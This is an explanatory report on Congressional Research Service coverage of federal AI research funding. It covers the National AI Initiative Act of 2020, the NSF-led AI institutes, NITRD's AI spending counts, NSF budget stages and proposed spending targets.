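# Congressional Research Service reports on federal AI research funding and the National AI Research Resource

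## What the Congressional Research Service does and which reports cover AI research

The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, researches policy for the members and committees of the United States Congress. It is nonpartisan and does not recommend policies. Its analysts have written regularly about artificial intelligence (AI) since 2021, and several of their reports bear on how the federal government pays for AI research. That subject includes the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which is the basic federal law on AI research, the yearly budgets of the agencies that fund the work, and the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). NAIRR provides researchers with shared computing, data, models and training, and several bills would make it permanent. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which runs NAIRR and is a major funder of university research outside medicine,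 appears throughout.

### Analysis without recommendations

Senator Robert La Follette and Representative John M. Nelson, both of Wisconsin, persuaded Congress to create CRS in 1914. For half a century, its staff mostly looked up facts and passed on research that others had done. In 1970 Congress gave the unit its present name and directed it to do more analysis of its own. *The Congressional Research Service and the American Legislative Process* (Congressional Research Service, 2011) recounts this history and explains why CRS takes no side.

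Part of the explanation is the separation of powers. The executive branch has millions of employees and knows far more about its own programs than Congress does, so Congress could hardly oversee it while relying on it for facts. Congress therefore keeps three research agencies outside the President's control: CRS, the Congressional Budget Office for budget estimates, and the Government Accountability Office for audits. The rest of the explanation is that most members win their primaries largely by their own efforts and decide for themselves how to vote, and they want information from someone with no stake in the outcome. CRS serves all members equally, whatever their party or seniority, so if it endorsed a bill, it would be working for some of them against others.

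The U.S. Code requires the Librarian of Congress to grant CRS "complete research independence" and requires CRS to carry out its duties "without partisan bias".

The AI reports follow this rule by presenting competing arguments without choosing between them. Harris (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described people who wanted to slow AI development until research and policy caught up, then people who wanted more federal money for it, and left the choice to Congress. On a shift of research money toward the Department of Defense, the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) likewise gives what supporters "may argue" and then what opponents might answer. Anyone who cites CRS as favoring NAIRR or a bigger research budget has misread it. The analysts still exercise judgment, though less visibly, when they decide which options to list.

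Neutrality about policy has not kept CRS from producing numbers of its own. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) left its usual government-wide analysis of research and development (R&D) out of the budget documents for fiscal year 2026. CRS asked OMB for the underlying data, received it by email in July 2025, and calculated the total itself. (A federal fiscal year, or FY, runs from October 1 to September 30 and takes the name of the year in which it ends.)

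### How the work reaches the public

For most of CRS's history, its reports became public only when someone in Congress chose to release them. In 2018, Congress required the Library of Congress to put the reports online. In March 2019, Librarian of Congress Carla Hayden said the public had had access for less than half a year (Price, 2019, *More Types of Congressional Research Service (CRS) Reports Added to Official Congress.gov*). Since March 2025, readers have also been able to search the reports within Congress.gov, the official site for bills and laws (Ferguson, 2025, *Improved Public Access to CRS Reports on Congress.gov*). For reports too old for that site, the Law Library of Congress's *How can I find CRS reports?* lists the collections at EveryCRSReport.com and the University of North Texas, as well as a subscription database. It adds that readers can ask their member of Congress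 to request a copy from CRS.

Besides its public reports, the Congressional Research Service lists confidential memoranda, briefings, seminars and expert testimony among its services. Its director, Karen Donfried, assured members at a June 2026 hearing that nobody would ever know what they had asked the agency, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*.

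CRS also has a legal duty to write the official summaries of bills, but it has fallen behind. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026) covers the same hearing, where Donfried described an attempt to clear the backlog with AI. Over two years, CRS tried six models on about 1,000 bills, and less than 3% of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. Models improved quickly during that period, so the figure probably includes systems that were outdated by the time of the hearing. Donfried asked for $1.6 million a year for a more specialized, confidential model and five technical staff. In the meantime, CRS prioritizes bills headed for a floor vote, and the backlog consists mostly of bills that never get that far. A research bill waiting in committee can therefore go without an official summary for some time, leaving readers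 to work from its text.

### The reports on AI research

Five reports matter most here. CRS gives each a number, which stays the same when the text changes.

The oldest of these reports is R46795, an overview that Laurie Harris, a CRS analyst in science and technology policy, published on May 19, 2021. It covers what AI is, what the federal government is doing about it, and which issues Congress might take up. It has sections on public and private funding and on federal investment in the light of international competition. Harris cited research suggesting that different definitions of AI research can lead to significantly different findings about investment and competition, a warning that applies to every later attempt to count AI spending. Other parts of the report are dated. Its everyday examples of AI are spam filters, voice assistants, lending decisions and search results, and Harris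 wrote that most analysts thought general AI unlikely for a decade or longer.

In August 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, Harris updated the overview for the 2023–2024 Congress in R47644, *Artificial Intelligence: Overview, Recent Advances, and Considerations for the 118th Congress*. A third Harris report, R48555 (2025), compares how the United States and other governments regulate AI. It covers regulation more than funding, but is included here because AI laws and bills often contain both research programs and regulation.

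The other two are budget reports. R48694, which Emily G. Blevins coordinated, is the FY2026 edition of a series on federal R&D funding. It covers how much the President requested and Congress provided for R&D at the five agencies that account for about 92% of the requested total, and it mentions AI only as one of several research priorities. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026), R48783, covers only NSF and compares the FY2026 request with the bills then before Congress and with the agency's past funding.

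Harris wrote the first three of these reports and the NSF section of R48694, so when the reports agree on a figure, they often reflect one analyst's reading of the same agency documents. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the figure is right, and it is better to check the figure against those documents.

### From authorization to appropriation

Every figure in the budget reports belongs to a stage in a process, and figures from different stages can differ by billions of dollars.

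An *authorization* is a law that sets up a program or agency activity. It may name a sum for each year, but it provides no money. Agencies then draft their budgets, OMB revises and approves them, and the President sends the result to Congress as the *budget request*, which Congress may ignore. An *appropriation* provides the money. Congress normally passes twelve regular appropriations bills a year, and NSF's money is in the one for Commerce, Justice, Science and related agencies. If a fiscal year starts without these laws, Congress can pass a continuing resolution, which temporarily funds agencies at roughly the previous year's level. Otherwise, funding lapses, as it did at the start of FY2026.

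NSF's path through FY2026 shows how far apart the stages can be.

| Date | Stage | Amount for NSF in FY2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2022 | Authorization, in the CHIPS and Science Act | $17.8 billion |
| May 30, 2025 | President's detailed request | $3.9 billion |
| July 17, 2025 | Bill from the Senate committee | $9.0 billion |
| September 12, 2025 | Bill from the House committee | $7.0 billion |
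| November 12, 2025 | Continuing resolution, through January 30, 2026 | FY2025 level ($9.1 billion for a full year) |
| January 23, 2026 | Full-year appropriation | $8.75 billion |

Congress appropriated more than twice what the President requested for NSF, but 3% less than the year before and about half of what it had authorized, a shortfall of $9.1 billion. A writer could truthfully report any one of these comparisons.

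An appropriation gives an agency *budget authority*, which the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal R&D Funding, by Budget Function* (2026) defines as the main legal authorization to enter into obligations that result in outlays. The agency can then sign grants and contracts and pay out the money later, sometimes in another fiscal year. This is one reason totals for a past year can change. OMB put federal R&D for FY2025 at 5% below FY2024, although Congress had funded both years at the same level. The Congressional Research Service could not determine why, but its possible explanations included money from earlier years in the FY2024 figure and transfers out of research within accounts that also fund other things.

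Congress appropriates NSF's money to six broad accounts, such as research or education, and rarely gives a research field such as AI its own line. Committees instead give guidance on fields in the reports they attach to their bills. For FY2026, the Senate committee directed NSF to spend no less on AI research than the FY2024 enacted level, while the House committee expressed general support but named no amount. The final explanatory statement adopted both reports by reference and added no further guidance on AI research spending. The President's request included a figure for AI at NSF, but the appropriation has no matching line to compare it with.

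### Why the version date matters

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) revises its reports as events develop. On the public CRS site, *About Site & FAQs* explains that "new" means a first publication, "updated" means the content has changed, and "archived" means the report was current when published and CRS has not revised it since. The U.S. Code requires the site to show each report's status, number, and release date.

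The funding information in the two budget reports depends on their dates. R48783 is dated January 6, 2026, when NSF was running on the continuing resolution, so the Congressional Research Service could describe only what the request and the two committee bills "would" provide. The President signed the full-year appropriation seventeen days later. R48694 first appeared on September 3, 2025, and was updated on December 23, 2025, still before the appropriation. Only the version of April 17, 2026 gives the enacted $8.75 billion. According to that version, NSF "would have seen" its R&D funding fall by 55% under the request. A citation to R48694 without a date could refer to the version with the enacted amount or to one published months before the appropriation.

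EveryCRSReport.com makes changes to Congressional Research Service (CRS) reports easy to find. Its comparison page for CRS's *Policy and Legislative Research for Congressional Staff* (2019), for example, shows text that CRS had removed by May 2026 in red strikethrough and text it had added in blue.

Some mismatches between reports come from different baselines, not different dates. Congress enacted $9,060 million for NSF for FY2025, including $234 million for building research facilities that it labeled emergency spending. President Trump rejected the label in March 2025, and NSF lost the use of that money, leaving $8,826 million available. R48783 compares the FY2026 request with the enacted amount and gives a cut of $5.2 billion, while R48694 compares it with the available amount and gives a cut of $4.9 billion. Both figures are correct. The choice of baseline matters more for the final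 FY2026 appropriation, which is $310 million below the enacted FY2025 amount but only $76 million below the available amount.

### What CRS has published since

The most recent guide to CRS's work in this area is the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a list of AI products updated on November 20, 2026. Its twelve headings include defense, health care, elections and data centers, but not research funding. The list includes R48555 and R48694 but omits R46795 and R47644, which were both on the February 2025 version, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

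The list includes no product on NAIRR and no report on FY2027 funding, which suggests but doesn't prove that none exist. CRS describes the list as a selection and leaves out products that only touch on AI. The list also omits R48783, which has pages on NSF's budget. CRS may have written about NAIRR in memoranda that only congressional offices have seen. An FY2027 edition of the R&D funding report could still appear, since the FY2025 edition, CRS's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2024), is dated December 9, more than two months into the fiscal year it covers.

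For now, the FY2027 figures have to come from outside CRS. The Consortium of Social Science Associations' *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (May 2026) lists the President's request for NSF at $3,963.2 million and the House bill at $7,000 million. Both are almost identical to the White House's and House committee's starting figures the year before, when Congress settled on $8,750 million.

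## The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, its coordinating office and the AI institutes

Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 as Division E of the defense authorization act for FY2021. It became law on January 1, 2021, and most of its deadlines run from that date. The Act creates a federal AI research program, sets up several bodies to coordinate it, and assigns duties to the agencies that do or fund the work. It places almost no obligations on companies. In R46795, the Congressional Research Service called the Act "expansive" and listed its provisions section by section. The list follows the statute closely but omits the amounts Congress authorized and the program's end date.

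### What the Act requires

Section 5101 requires the President to run a National AI Initiative. Its purposes are to keep the United States ahead in AI research, lead the world in trustworthy AI, prepare the workforce, and coordinate research among civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. According to the United States Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), the Initiative ends ten years after enactment, on January 1, 2031. Four bodies run it or advise on it:

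- The National AI Initiative Office (section 5102) belongs to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). It supports the two committees below and is the contact point on federal AI work for agencies, companies, universities and states.
- An interagency committee (5103) coordinates the agencies' programs. It had two years to write a strategic plan and must update it at least every three years. Each year it also proposes a coordinated AI budget and reports to Congress on AI spending and the AI institutes.
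- An advisory committee (5104), whose members the Secretary of Commerce appoints from universities, companies, nonprofits and federal laboratories, reviews the Initiative and reports at least every three years. Its subjects include "progress toward artificial general intelligence".
- A task force (5106) had twelve members, four each from the federal government, universities and private organizations. Its job was to study whether to create NAIRR and to draw up a plan for it. The Act ended the task force 90 days after its final report.

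The remaining research provisions assign work to specific agencies. NSF must support a network of AI institutes (5201) and fund AI research and education more broadly (5401), including grants that help universities hire AI faculty. Congress also told NSF to try faster grants for five years, starting with AI, using short project descriptions and internal review. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards, must support standards for trustworthy AI and develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks (5301). The Department of Energy must fund research on topics such as large-scale simulation and AI hardware, and make computing at its national laboratories available for AI work (5501).

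### What already existed

Much of the Act was existing policy. In February 2019, President Trump issued Executive Order 13859, which established the American AI Initiative. The order directed research agencies to consider AI a priority when preparing their budget requests. It also called for opening federal data and computing resources to AI developers, working on technical standards and training workers. However, a later President can revoke an executive order, and an order cannot authorize appropriations.

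When the White House announced the new office in January 2021, it listed what Congress had put into law. The list includes the order's five lines of effort (research investment, data and computing, standards, the workforce, and work with allies), regular updates to the national AI research plan, a yearly total of federal AI research spending, and the AI institutes, which NSF and the White House had announced in 2020. The White House described the risk framework and the plan for NAIRR as expansions of its 2019 directives. The list omits the advisory committee and the authorized amounts.

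The interagency committee also began before the Act, as the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which the White House set up in May 2018, nine months before the executive order. On January 5, 2021, the White House gave it a new charter and a broader membership so that it could fill the role in the Act. The White House said this made the Select Committee permanent, but the Act does not require it to be. The Act allows the OSTP director to "establish or designate" an interagency committee without naming one, and the Initiative that the committee serves has an end date.

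### The authorized amounts

The text of the law, U.S. Congress' *National AI Initiative Act* (2021), authorizes five years of funding for three agencies, in millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | NSF | NIST | Department of Energy | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 868.0 | 64.0 | 200.0 | 1,132.0 |
| 2022 | 911.4 | 70.4 | 214.0 | 1,195.8 |
| 2023 | 957.0 | 77.4 | 229.0 | 1,263.4 |
| 2024 | 1,004.8 | 85.2 | 245.0 | 1,335.0 |
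| 2025 | 1,055.1 | 93.7 | 262.2 | 1,410.9 |
| Five years | 4,796.3 | 390.7 | 1,150.1 | 6,337.1 |

NSF accounts for three quarters of the total authorized. The authorized amounts grow by 5% a year for NSF, 10% for NIST and 7% for the Department of Energy. Congress also authorized $10 million, for FY2021 only, for an AI center at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. It authorized no separate amount for the AI institutes, whose funding under section 5201 depends on what Congress appropriates.

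The table doesn't show what the agencies received, and NIST probably received less than Congress authorized. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science*, a July 2026 hearing paper from the House Science Committee, puts NIST's FY2026 funding for AI activities at $56 million, below even the $64 million authorized for FY2021. The President requested $73 million for FY2027. The $56 million and $73 million figures cover a single budget program, so they may miss some AI work elsewhere in the agency.

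The last authorized year ended on September 30, 2025, and Congress appears not to have renewed the amounts. In January 2026, the House committee was still gathering material for bills to reauthorize the Act, according to another hearing paper, the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). The bills that followed mostly deal with new work:

- A bipartisan Senate bill from February, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would give a legal basis to NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced AI models. Its table of contents has no section renewing the 2020 amounts.
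- In the House, H.R. 9363 would amend the 2020 Act to establish a center for AI research and evaluation. The Science Committee advanced it on June 25, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill tracker from the American Institute of Physics.
- The House Science Committee also approved a bill on AI literacy in schools by 34 votes to 1, and one on voluntary templates for documenting AI models by 35 to 0.
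- H.R. 9334 would support AI fellowships through NSF and have NIST describe the skills that AI jobs need, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*.

Any of these bills that is not law by early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will expire.

The lapse removes Congress's statement of how much it thinks these programs should cost, but it does not end the agencies' duties or prevent Congress from funding the programs. Congress often appropriates money for programs whose authorized amounts have run out, and it funded NSF for FY2026 as usual.

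### The office since 2021

OSTP launched the National AI Initiative Office on January 12, 2021, eleven days after the Act became law. Its founding director was Lynne Parker, then deputy US chief technology officer, and the Select Committee was to oversee it, according to *OSTP News* (2021), a post by ACM SIGAI, a professional society for AI researchers. Parker was on loan from the University of Tennessee, according to her OECD profile, *Lynne Parker*. Under the Act, the office is also expected to borrow staff from federal agencies.

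The coordinating office still exists on paper. Its name is on a November 2024 budget report, and in July 2025 the Government Accountability Office counted it among ten executive branch groups with a role in overseeing or advising on federal AI. An April 2026 copy of the United States Code still requires OSTP to have the office and appoint its director.

How much the office does now is harder to establish. The House Science Committee's January 2026 summary of the Act names OSTP as the Initiative's coordinator and doesn't mention the office. Congress funds OSTP through one account and generally doesn't divide the money among its activities. The account has stayed at about $8 million, and the President requested the same for FY2027. According to the House Science Committee, it paid for the equivalent of 24 full-time staff in FY2025 and an estimated 33 in FY2026. These numbers cover all of OSTP,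 which also handles subjects such as quantum computing and biotechnology, so the office's own staff can only be a fraction of the total, not counting any people on loan whose home agencies pay them. A better source would be the yearly estimate that the Act requires OSTP to send Congress, which covers what the office needs and each agency's contribution.

CRS has asked how well the government is carrying out the Act. In 2021, R46795 said Congress could either hold off on new laws and oversee how the agencies implemented this one, or legislate further because AI was developing so quickly. In August 2023, R47644 suggested that Congress might consider whether existing federal mechanisms were sufficient for AI oversight and policymaking.

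The House committee's January 2026 paper reports what agencies have done on some of the individual duties. NIST has produced its risk management framework, and NSF went beyond the task force's study by launching a NAIRR pilot in 2024. It is less clear whether a new strategic plan has been published. NSF asked for public comments on a new version in April 2025, but the committee's paper still lists publication as something the administration had recommended that OSTP do.

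### How an AI institute works

An AI institute is a research partnership with one lead organization, usually a university, and several others. Under section 5201, it must work either on AI in one sector, such as health, education or agriculture, or on a problem common to many AI systems, such as trustworthiness. A sector institute must also study the ethical, safety and security implications of using AI in that sector. Besides research, the funding can pay for datasets, places to test AI systems, access to computing, and education. All funding recipients must be based in the United States.

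Applicants compete for institute awards, and reviewers from inside and outside government judge the proposals. The agency also has to check that a new institute wouldn't needlessly duplicate an existing one. An award lasts five years, after which the institute can apply for another five and the agency reviews it again on merit.

The National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024) describes 25 institutes. Seven started in 2020, before the Act, eleven in 2021 and seven in 2023. The council, a White House body that coordinates science policy across agencies, also names who pays for each:

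- NSF alone funds eight.
- The Department of Agriculture funds five, all of them on farming, forestry or food.
- NSF shares the other twelve with partners. Companies contribute to five of these: Accenture, Amazon and Google, IBM, and Intel, which supports two. The federal partners include the Departments of Homeland Security, Defense and Education.

Agencies put about $118.5 million into the institutes in 2023 and $69 million in 2024, and projected $72.3 million for 2025. Much of the 2024 drop comes from the timing of the Department of Agriculture's payments, so a single year's spending is a poor guide to the size of the program. Each of the department's five institutes received $8 million in FY2023. For FY2024 the department planned $4 million each for two of them and nothing for the other three, a fall of $32 million that would explain about two thirds of the decline.

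In July 2025, NSF, Capital One and Intel announced $100 million for five institutes and a central hub, an average of about $17 million per award. Three of the five institute awards renew institutes from 2020, so only two add to the earlier count of 25. The new institutes are one at Cornell for materials and one at Brown for AI assistants. The hub, at the University of California, Davis, connects the institutes with each other and with possible partners, and grew out of a pilot that began in 2022.

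### One institute, and the evidence on results

NSF chose the Institute for Student-AI Teaming (iSAT) in the first round of AI institutes in 2020, with the University of Colorado Boulder in the lead and nine other universities as principal partners. Teachers with large classes can't follow every group of students at once, so iSAT's researchers planned "AI partners" that would join group work and use speech, gestures and facial expressions to judge how engaged students were and who might feel left out.

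Five years later, the institute had built two AI partners that help groups discuss and reason together. More than 6,000 middle-school students and educators had benefited from the tools and from new lessons about AI, according to the National Science Foundation's *NSF announces $100 million investment in National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes awards*. NSF then renewed the institute, which will continue this work and help write a semester-long AI literacy course.

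The figure of 6,000 shows that the project reached classrooms, but it includes teachers and combines people who used the AI partners with people who only took the lessons. It can't show whether students learned more than they would have otherwise. That would require a comparison with similar classes that didn't use the tools, and NSF's announcement doesn't report one.

The evidence for other institutes is similar. NSF credits the Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning, at the University of Texas at Austin, with work on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. It calls this work a key technology behind major Google products and says it also powers Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, which come from other companies. NSF doesn't identify which of the institute's results any of these developers used. If NSF's account is right, a federal award helped produce technology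 that millions of people use.

The yearly report that the Act requires gives incomplete information about the institutes. The National Science and Technology Council's November 2024 edition still describes what the seven institutes started in 2020 "will" do and gives no results for them. It lists yearly funding for each of the five institutes that the Department of Agriculture supports, but readers have to look up the awards for the other twenty on NSF's website.

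Renewal may be the best evidence so far, since it requires passing a second merit review. Three of the seven original institutes were renewed in the July 2025 round. NSF's announcement doesn't mention the other four, two of which belong to the Department of Agriculture, so it isn't evidence that they failed.

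## How much the federal government spends on AI research

Congress rarely gives AI research its own line in the budget, so a government-wide total requires adding up what agencies report. The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) program, which coordinates federal computing research, does this. By its count, agencies outside the Department of Defense had about $3.3 billion for AI research in FY2025, roughly three times as much as in FY2020. Some of that growth may come from changes in what agencies label as AI. Defense spending on AI research is even harder to total, and published estimates for about the same period range from $1.5 billion to $5 billion.

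### How NITRD builds its count

NITRD began counting AI research spending with the FY2020 budget request, because Executive Order 13859 required agencies to account for AI research in a standard way. NITRD sorts federal computing research into twelve subject areas, including AI, and agencies report each program under the area that matches its main purpose. Programs mainly about AI make up *core AI*. The *AI crosscut* is the AI-related part of programs in the other eleven areas, such as robotics, cybersecurity and data management.

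Research on neuromorphic computing, which uses hardware loosely modeled on the brain, spans two categories. Work on chips optimized for neural networks is core AI. General neuromorphic research belongs under high-capability computing, and only its AI-related part enters the crosscut. Similarly, general methods for machine vision are core AI, while a project to build robots that use machine vision goes under robotics. Core AI and the crosscut don't overlap, so their amounts can be added without double counting.

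The weak point is how agencies decide which part of a program is AI-related. The agency tables in NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) suggest that they do it in very different ways:

- The National Institutes of Health (NIH) counted 40.3% of its data-management research as AI-related in FY2024, in FY2025 and in the FY2026 request. Its percentages for most other areas are just as steady, so it is probably applying fixed shares instead of adding up projects.
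- The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health counted all of its data-management research in all three years.
- The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) reported no crosscut at all, although it had $677 million for electronics research and $185 million for cybersecurity in FY2024.

This matters most for NIH, which counted $980 million in AI research spending in FY2024, nearly a third of the total outside the Defense Department. If NIH does count fixed shares of its computing budget as AI research, its figure will rise and fall with that budget even if its researchers do the same amount of AI work.

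### Spending outside defense

R46795, the Congressional Research Service overview from May 2021, covers the first two years of the series. For FY2021, the President requested $912 million for core AI and $590 million for the crosscut, about $1.5 billion in total. The FY2020 amounts were $660 million and $466 million, about $1.1 billion in total. Defense agencies did not report AI figures to NITRD at the time.

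They do now, and NITRD's May 2026 totals include them. Subtracting the Defense Department and DARPA gives figures that are roughly comparable with the earlier ones, in millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Stage | Core AI | AI crosscut | Total outside the Defense Department |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | Enacted | 660 | 466 | 1,126 |
| 2021 | Request | 912 | 590 | 1,502 |
| 2024 | Actual | 1,555 | 1,550 | 3,106 |
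| 2025 | Estimate | 1,604 | 1,733 | 3,337 |
| 2026 | Request | 1,252 | 935 | 2,187 |

With defense included, the last three totals are $3,911 million, $4,191 million and $2,823 million. The FY2025 total with defense is about 2% of the $192 billion the government had for all R&D that year.

The crosscut has grown faster than core AI, almost quadrupling between FY2020 and FY2025. I expect some of this growth is relabeling, since the crosscut, unlike core AI, depends on agencies' own estimates, but NITRD's tables don't show whether it is.

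An older table on the NITRD website supplies the missing FY2023 figure, $3,122 million in actual spending. It also lists $2,978 million enacted for FY2024 and $3,316 million requested for FY2025. NITRD labels this series "nondefense", but a chart note lists several Defense Department offices among the contributors. For core AI in FY2024, the older table lists $1,789 million, compared with $1,555 million excluding defense in the newer one. Adding DARPA's $322 million to the newer figure and removing one-time supplemental money gives $1,799 million, which is close enough to the older figure to suggest that the older series included DARPA. The two series are therefore better kept separate.

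The $2.8 billion requested for FY2026 is a third less than the FY2025 estimate. NITRD calls the request a "targeted, coordinated, and performance-driven strategy" and explains the drop by saying that agencies often end up spending more than they requested on high-priority research, and that they are looking for savings. The agency figures suggest that broader research cuts are a simpler explanation. The President had proposed cutting all R&D by 41% at NIH and 55% at NSF. Those two agencies account for more than three quarters of the decline in AI funding outside defense, and NIH's AI figure also falls by 41%.

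Congress rejected those cuts. According to the April 2026 version of R48694, the Congressional Research Service report on federal R&D, NIH's research funding rose $458 million and NSF's total fell 3%. NITRD published its supplement after these appropriations became law but kept the requested amounts and noted that they might not reflect final spending. Actual AI research spending for FY2026 is probably much closer to the FY2025 level than to $2.8 billion.

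### Defense spending and foreign comparisons

R46795 gives two figures for defense AI research funding in FY2020. In the section on funding, the Congressional Research Service (CRS) put the enacted amount at $5.0 billion, the same as the FY2021 request. CRS took this Bloomberg Government estimate from Stanford University's *AI Index 2021*. Later, in a comparison with other countries, CRS put FY2020 funding at "approximately $4 billion". It referred to this figure as already noted, but cited no source and didn't explain the difference.

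The $5.0 billion figure is better to cite because a reader can trace it, but R46795 itemizes less than a fifth of it. From the FY2021 request, the report lists $568 million for DARPA; $250 million for Project Maven, which put AI into existing military systems; and $132 million for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which coordinated the Defense Department's AI work.

Other counts are far lower. Peterson (2021), in *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative*, put the Defense Department's yearly budget for AI R&D at about $1.5 billion. The defense entries in NITRD's tables total $806 million for FY2024, $855 million for FY2025 and $636 million in the FY2026 request. The counts probably differ in where they draw the line between research and the development of military systems, and a project like Maven could fall on either side. The lower figures are therefore not evidence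 of a decline from $5.0 billion.

CRS also reported $1.8 billion in unclassified federal AI contracts for FY2020, $1.4 billion of it from the Defense Department. Agencies use contracts for both research and ordinary purchases, so this amount can't simply be added to other figures for research spending. CRS warned that the contract database can show broad trends but may be too unreliable for drawing conclusions about policy.

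Its warning about comparisons was broader. Figures can differ by year, by type of investment and by who reports them, and the AI Index group had found no accepted standard for measuring public investment in AI and no consistent data across countries. CRS's own list of foreign spending illustrates the problem:

- For China, it cited an estimate of a few billion dollars in government AI research spending in 2018, and noted that others had suggested tens of billions.
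- Germany and France had pledged €3 billion and €1.5 billion by the end of 2020. CRS did not know whether they had spent the money.
- Canada had committed $125 million over five years.

A one-year estimate, a pledge and a five-year commitment can't be ranked against each other, or against a US figure that may or may not include defense.

### AI's share of the National Science Foundation

For FY2026, the President proposed raising the National Science Foundation's AI funding to $655.2 million, up 3.1% from $635.7 million in FY2024, while cutting the agency's total budget from $9.06 billion to $3.9 billion, according to Congressional Research Service report R48783. AI's share of the agency's budget would have risen from 7% to about 17%.

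The same request would have cut 65% from the budget of the directorate for computer and information science, which funds more AI research than any other part of NSF. According to NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of the request, the directorate's AI funding would have fallen less steeply, from $342 million to $285 million. Increases in AI funding for biology, the geosciences, and mathematics and physics would have more than offset that drop, with biology alone rising from $20 million to $50 million.

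AI would have made up 82% of the directorate's total, up from 35% in FY2024, because the total would have dropped to $346 million. Only about $62 million would have remained for computer science that NSF doesn't label as AI, down from $647 million. That cut could hurt AI too, since AI systems depend on advances in areas such as chips, networks and software.

NSF notes that its AI figure may overlap with other topics and programs. For example, a grant for AI in biotechnology could appear under both AI and biotechnology, so adding up NSF's priority areas could count some money twice.

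The increase also disappears in NITRD's tables, which count the spending differently. They put core AI and the crosscut at NSF at $825 million for FY2024 and $517 million in the FY2026 request, a cut of 37%. Core AI alone falls by 25%. Neither agency explains why the two counts move in opposite directions, and I would not cite the 3.1% increase without mentioning the discrepancy. Both counts for FY2024 are below the $1,004.8 million that the 2020 Act authorized for NSF's AI work that year.

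| NSF budget, in millions of dollars | Total | AI, by NSF's count | AI's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FY2024 plan | 9,060.0 | 635.7 | 7.0% |
| FY2026 request | 3,903.2 | 655.2 | 16.8% |
| FY2026 enacted | 8,750.0 | No figure | |
| FY2027 request | 3,963.2 | 655.2 | 16.5% |
| FY2027 House bill | 7,000.0 | No figure | |
| FY2027 Senate draft | about 8,800 | No figure | |

If NSF spent the requested $655.2 million on AI out of the much larger budget Congress enacted for FY2026, AI's share of the budget would be 7.5%, about the same as in FY2024.

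For FY2027 the President requested the same amount for AI. This time the request counts as a decrease because the House Science Committee compares it with the higher FY2025 plan. The committee also reports NSF's estimate that the share of proposals NSF funds, across all fields, would fall from 18% to 7%.

The Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee did not publish its draft bills until November 12, according to *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026). The bills would give NSF a modest increase, whereas the House had backed a 20% cut. The committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, puts NSF's funding at about $8.8 billion and lists AI among the fields the money is meant to support, but does not specify an amount for AI. NSF is funded by a continuing resolution through December 11, 2026 (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now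 to the President*).

### How much would be enough

Two official bodies proposed spending targets around the time the 2020 Act became law. In June 2020, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, recommended raising spending on nondefense AI research from $1 billion in FY2020 to $10 billion in FY2030. In March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in 2018, recommended doubling that spending every year until it reached $32 billion in FY2026. The commission also recommended raising spending on defense AI research to $8 billion by 2025.

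Spending appears to have been on track for the first target through FY2025. Growth at a constant percentage rate from $1 billion to $10 billion would reach about $3.2 billion that year, and the estimate is $3.3 billion. Staying on that path would have taken about $4 billion in FY2026, but the President requested $2.2 billion. Reaching $10 billion by FY2030 now means tripling the FY2025 level in five years, which will be harder if some of the past growth came from relabeling existing research.

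Federal funding never came close to the commission's target. The commission's path to it called for $16 billion in FY2025, about five times what agencies had. *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes the same comparison using $3.3 billion for agency funding. CSIS describes that figure as money invested, but it matches the amount requested for FY2025 in NITRD's older table. The later estimate is similar, so funding still falls far short of the commission's path.

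$32 billion would be more than three and a half times NSF's FY2026 appropriation and nearly half of what the President requested that year for R&D outside the Defense Department. I doubt agencies could have found enough good projects and reviewers while doubling their programs five years in a row, even with the money.

The commission's leaders, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and former deputy defense secretary Robert Work, thought the risk was spending too little. They expected the government to need "hundreds of billions" of dollars in the coming years and, according to Peterson, wrote that fears of deficit spending should not prevent this spending.

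CSIS argues that companies do less research than would be best for society because research benefits people other than those who pay for it. The shortfall is largest for early-stage work and for subjects such as interpretability (understanding how AI systems reach their outputs), security and privacy, where a single company may see little short-term return. CSIS also argues that public research complements private research by creating knowledge that companies build on. Its examples include federal support for early AI programs in the 1950s and for work on neural networks. This is a good argument for publicly funding some kinds of AI research, but it doesn't establish whether Congress should provide $3 billion or $32 billion.

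Most of the opposing arguments in R46795 come from an earlier debate over the America COMPETES Acts of 2007 and 2010, which aimed to double federal funding for the physical sciences and engineering, including NSF's budget. The Congressional Research Service recorded that opponents preferred research tax credits or lower regulatory costs, and some worried about the national debt. Congress never appropriated as much as those laws authorized.

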